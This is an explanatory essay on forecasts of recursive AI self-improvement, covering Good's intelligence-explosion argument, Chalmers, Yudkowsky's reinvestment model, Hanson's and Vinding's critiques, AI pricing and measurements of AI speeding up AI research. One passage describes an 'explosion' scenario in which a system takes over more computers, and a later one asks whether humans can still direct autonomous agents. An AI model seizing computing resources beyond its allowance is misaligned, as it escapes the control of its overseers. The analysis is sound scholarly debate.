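
OpenAI Five played Dota 2 far better than most people but learned it far less efficiently, since it took 45,000 years' worth of practice. If Norwegians have become worse at arithmetic because they use digital tools for sums, they can now do more arithmetic than before with a phone, but less without one.

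Forecasts sometimes shift from one meaning to another. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the "workforces" of the leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents, and that the agents will get smarter every month. A company could add that many agents just by buying chips, without making them any smarter.

### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

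A given level of AI performance can get cheaper while the best available performance gets more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks had come from models that cost more to run.

There is also a dispute about which price to use. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, but newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. Suppose an old model and a new one attempt the same task:

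| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens used in each attempt | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Price of each attempt | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 40% | 90% |
| Price of each completed task | 25 cents | 22 cents |

The price per token has fallen by 80 percent, the price per attempt has doubled, and the price per completed task has hardly changed. If checking each attempt also takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the total cost of a completed task falls from $2.75 to $1.33. This total is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants the work done.

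Even the price per completed task depends on the harness as well as the model. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, each percentage point cost about $415 with the standard harness and $190 with OpenAI's adapter.

Comparing the price with that of human work is even harder. The Decoder reports that METR tried to do this using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both estimates came to about 16 hours of human work to make training one percent faster, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on improving a recent record. A model that spent it all would have to speed up training by more than about 4 percent to be cheaper than people. METR considers its estimate of the human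 cost very uncertain, partly because people spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

Cheaper work can also lead to higher spending, because people buy more of it. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart records how much AI work the researchers used and doesn't show how much more they discovered.

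### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

The different meanings matter most in the argument that machines will improve themselves until they leave us far behind. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made it in a single paragraph in 1965. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the paragraph in full. In steps, with one that Good left unstated, it runs:

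1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on (the unstated step).
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

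Being more intelligent could mean being better at every intellectual task. In that sense, if people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself. This argument requires only that intelligence can be ranked, not that the differences can be measured. But thousands of people may work on a modern AI system, and a machine that surpasses each of them individually may not surpass them all working together. Running many copies of the machine might make up for that.

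A more serious problem is that the new machine, though better than people at designing machines, may not be able to design one better than itself. Even if every machine can design a better one, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine scores 100 at designing machines, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before. The next two machines score 175 and 187.5, and later scores keep rising but never reach 200, so there is no explosion on this scale.

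Now suppose that more intelligence means more copies of a machine that is only as good as a competent engineer. No single copy meets Good's definition, but a million copies can do more engineering than any person. They might find a way to run two million copies on the same chips, and the two million might find further efficiency gains. The number of copies could grow quickly until the gains run out or the work requires new chips. That would be an explosion in the amount of competent engineering, but it doesn't follow that machines will have ideas beyond any human's, if that is what Good's conclusion means.

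The argument fails earlier if intelligence is efficiency in learning, because a fast learner may not yet know how to design anything. Small children pick up languages more easily than most adults do, but none has designed a better learner. A machine that learns efficiently could study machine design and perhaps master it quickly, but Good would still have to add that a more efficient way of learning exists and that the machine would find it.

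### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument in 2010 that doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". It appears in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Chalmers considers the following reasonable:

- People can create systems that are better at programming than people are.
- Systems that are better at programming can create systems that are better still.
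- Improvements in programming go along with improvements in various kinds of reasoning.

If so, he says, we should expect those kinds of reasoning to explode unless something prevents it. This answers the objection that intelligence has many parts, because only one ability has to amplify itself, as long as others increase with it. Davis complained in his review of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity. MIRI replies that Bostrom did this only to simplify. Bostrom himself wrote that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

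But "better at programming" only ranks systems, so the improvements could keep shrinking, as they did from 100 towards 200. Chalmers later said that the key issue is the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis rules out shrinking gains, but it requires a scale on which we can tell whether two gains are equal.

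Abilities might also stop improving together. They improve together in today's language models partly because developers train larger models on more text about every subject. That reason wouldn't apply to a system that improved itself mainly by practising programming. MIRI lists as an open question whether other abilities would lag far behind the one that improves explosively.

### Returns on reinvestment

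Yudkowsky turned the argument into a question about returns. If a system uses its ability to improve itself, how much more ability does it get back? To introduce the question he describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he isn't claiming that minds behave like uranium. Each neutron in a reactor leads on average to *k* more, each of those leads to another *k*, and so on. The number that eventually result from one neutron, including itself, is

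*1 + k + k² + k³ + …*

The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the time between rounds as well as the return. A system that can rewrite its own software in an afternoon could go through many rounds while another waits for a chip factory to be built.

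Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). The easy improvements run out, and each further one takes much more work. If a million units of work return only their natural logarithm, the system gains 13.8 units. Reinvesting those raises the gain by about 0.00001.
- **Combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AI gradually speeds up the world economy, as the economist Robin Hanson expects, but no single system gets far ahead.
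- **Explosion** (*k* well above 1, with short delays). A system improves its software and takes over more computers, then uses its new abilities to improve itself again.

He thinks an explosion is plausible partly because evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each step from early hominids to modern humans. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI system might be able to make equivalent changes to itself.

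Physicists can find *k* by counting neutrons, but for intelligence its value depends on the scale. Suppose the systems that scored 10, 20, 40 and 80 each designed the next, and let *k* be the size of each gain relative to the last. The same four systems then give a different *k* on each scale. With the original scores, *k* is 2, which looks like an explosion. On a logarithmic scale, all the gains are equal and *k* is 1. On the scale that levels off below 100, each gain is half the last, so *k* is 0.5 and growth appears to be dying out.

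Fast progress also doesn't show that AI improvements amplify themselves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback from AI improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without moving this number closer to the threshold for self-amplification.

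Computer scientist Ed Felten argued in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, that a fizzle is quite likely. He points out that exponential growth needn't be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1 percent grows exponentially. Chess programs gained Elo rating points at a steady rate for over thirty years, even though computing power and the programs' methods were improving exponentially. If designing machines is like chess in this respect, machines will improve only slightly faster than linearly. In Felten's example, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a long time *T* it is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. It would grow about 2.3-fold between year 100 and year 200.

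The straight line in chess programs' Elo ratings is partly a result of how the ratings work. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of nearly 1.8 to 1, anywhere on the scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 means 100 to 1. Measured by these odds, the programs' skill would have grown exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but there is no obvious natural measure of skill at designing machines. He is still right to question Good's "unquestionably", because he needs only to show that diminishing returns are possible.

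### Is there one thing to improve?

Hanson (2011), in *The Betterness Explosion*, imagines someone who discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to get healthier, richer and sexier. This person then uses these gains to improve the theory, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because "betterness" covers many things that have little in common. Hanson thinks "intelligence" in the explosion argument means little more than mental betterness, so there is no easy way to increase it all at once unless one thing is holding many abilities back, as when a drugged person recovers. In an earlier post, he compared a mind to New York City, which works well because people have got many details right.

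The best reply is that the transformer and larger training runs have since improved translation, programming and exam results together. So a few general methods can improve many abilities, though the gains have been uneven. Hanson could answer that these improvements took many companies years of work and enormous investment. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) makes clear that Hanson is arguing against a *local* explosion, in which a small team and its AI system quickly overtake everyone else. He accepts that the whole economy might grow much faster with AI, and has estimated that it could double every month.

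Hanson's best historical example in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, is Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concludes that tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of users and builders. Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's results didn't feed back strongly enough into the work. The mouse helped his programmers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI system could improve its own ability to make further improvements.

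Magnus Vinding, who writes about ethics, goes further than Hanson. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), he describes cognitive abilities as tools, like hands and language, with no "special intelligence thing" behind them. Progress, he says, comes from many tools improving one another. For example, better materials make it easier to harvest energy, which leads to more knowledge and better materials. On this view, the ability to build better computers belongs to a whole economy, including miners, power stations and chip factories, rather than to any single machine. Vinding compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a useful number that depends on countless things and that nobody expects to explode once it reaches a certain level.

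This is a good argument against an explosion that depends on new hardware. But a system that improved only its own software would need no new mines or factories, at least until it had made the best use of its existing chips. Economic growth has also sometimes sped up a great deal, and Hanson himself counts up to three times in history when mutually improving tools substantially changed the world's growth rate. Those changes involved the whole world, so they are better evidence for a general speed-up than for a takeover by one machine.

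The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that we should ask about power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. People have far more power than their ancestors did because they have better technology, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is also a technology, so it could give people more power without escaping their control.

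In its reply to Davis, MIRI accepts that greater intelligence doesn't always bring proportionally more power, unless we define intelligence as a kind of power, in which case the connection is trivial. But machines might still gain a decisive advantage over us, as we have over chimpanzees, without being able to do everything. Earlier technology needed people to operate it, while AI agents can act for hours on their own. Whether their power adds to ours therefore depends on whether we can still direct them.

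MIRI also defends making rough predictions about vague quantities. It imagines a Sumerian merchant who notices, soon after the invention of writing, that good ideas lead to more good ideas, and predicts that writing will make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster. He has no unit of knowledge, and there turned out to be several kinds of knowledge explosion, but his prediction is still better than expecting nothing to change. This is a fair defence of saying that machines will become much more capable, though it would not justify the merchant in saying that knowledge will grow a billionfold.

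### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

People can study an intelligence explosion without measuring intelligence, by asking how much AI speeds up the research that improves AI. They usually call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*, but METR (2026) warns that people use the term for very different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, some mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some mean improvement that needs no people.

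Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase and ask when progress would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find further improvements. Progress is self-sustaining if this feedback makes algorithmic efficiency grow at an ever faster percentage rate even when the numbers of researchers and chips stay the same. Efficiency has a ratio scale, because doubling it halves the compute needed for the same result.

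Their condition multiplies three numbers:

*return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1*

The return to research compares how fast efficiency grows with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, chosen for convenience, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, progress keeps accelerating only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which requires at least 15 percent more effort for each point. A different capability scale would change the points gained per doubling and the effort gained per point, but not the product of these two numbers and the return. This test therefore avoids the problem that Yudkowsky's *k* had with the four systems.

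Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point. By this estimate the feedback isn't yet strong enough, since productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, however.

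This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent a point, which is below 9 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent a point, below both thresholds. The companies' research effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would lower the return again.

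The AI companies have published some figures of their own:

- According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent before it introduced its coding agent, Claude Code.
- Each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had done so 50 percent of the time.
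- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures show how much the work has changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who once wrote all their code themselves, later copied short pieces from chatbots, and now have agents that write whole files. But the figures measure different things, and none measures the speed of research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting some. Even if coding became eight times faster, research that was half coding would go only about 1.8 times faster. OpenAI's compute share records how much AI its researchers use, while the test of research decisions comes closest to measuring the AI's judgement.

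The feedback could also weaken after a promising start. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that may clear the low branches quickly but leave the high ones to people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem when AI can improve only one part of a process. Suppose training has two parts that each use 50 units of compute. If agents cut one part's compute to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. If they cut it to a hundredth, the total falls only to 50.5. Progress would accelerate at first and then almost stop until somebody improved the other part.

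An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Mathematics and programming might then advance quickly while other work changed slowly. Chalmers's argument would fail if this happened, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. But they think a narrow system might also discover a much more efficient way to learn, which could spread the gains to other abilities.

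Similar-sounding forecasts about self-improving AI can refer to different events. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could be compatible with the survey's, because a system might build its successor without any human help but take as long as people do.

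METR's note says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish to reduce the uncertainty, such as how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Companies could also run experiments in which some teams get more researchers and others get more computing power. More simply, they could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would hardly help, a million AI researchers might not help much either until they had more chips for their experiments.
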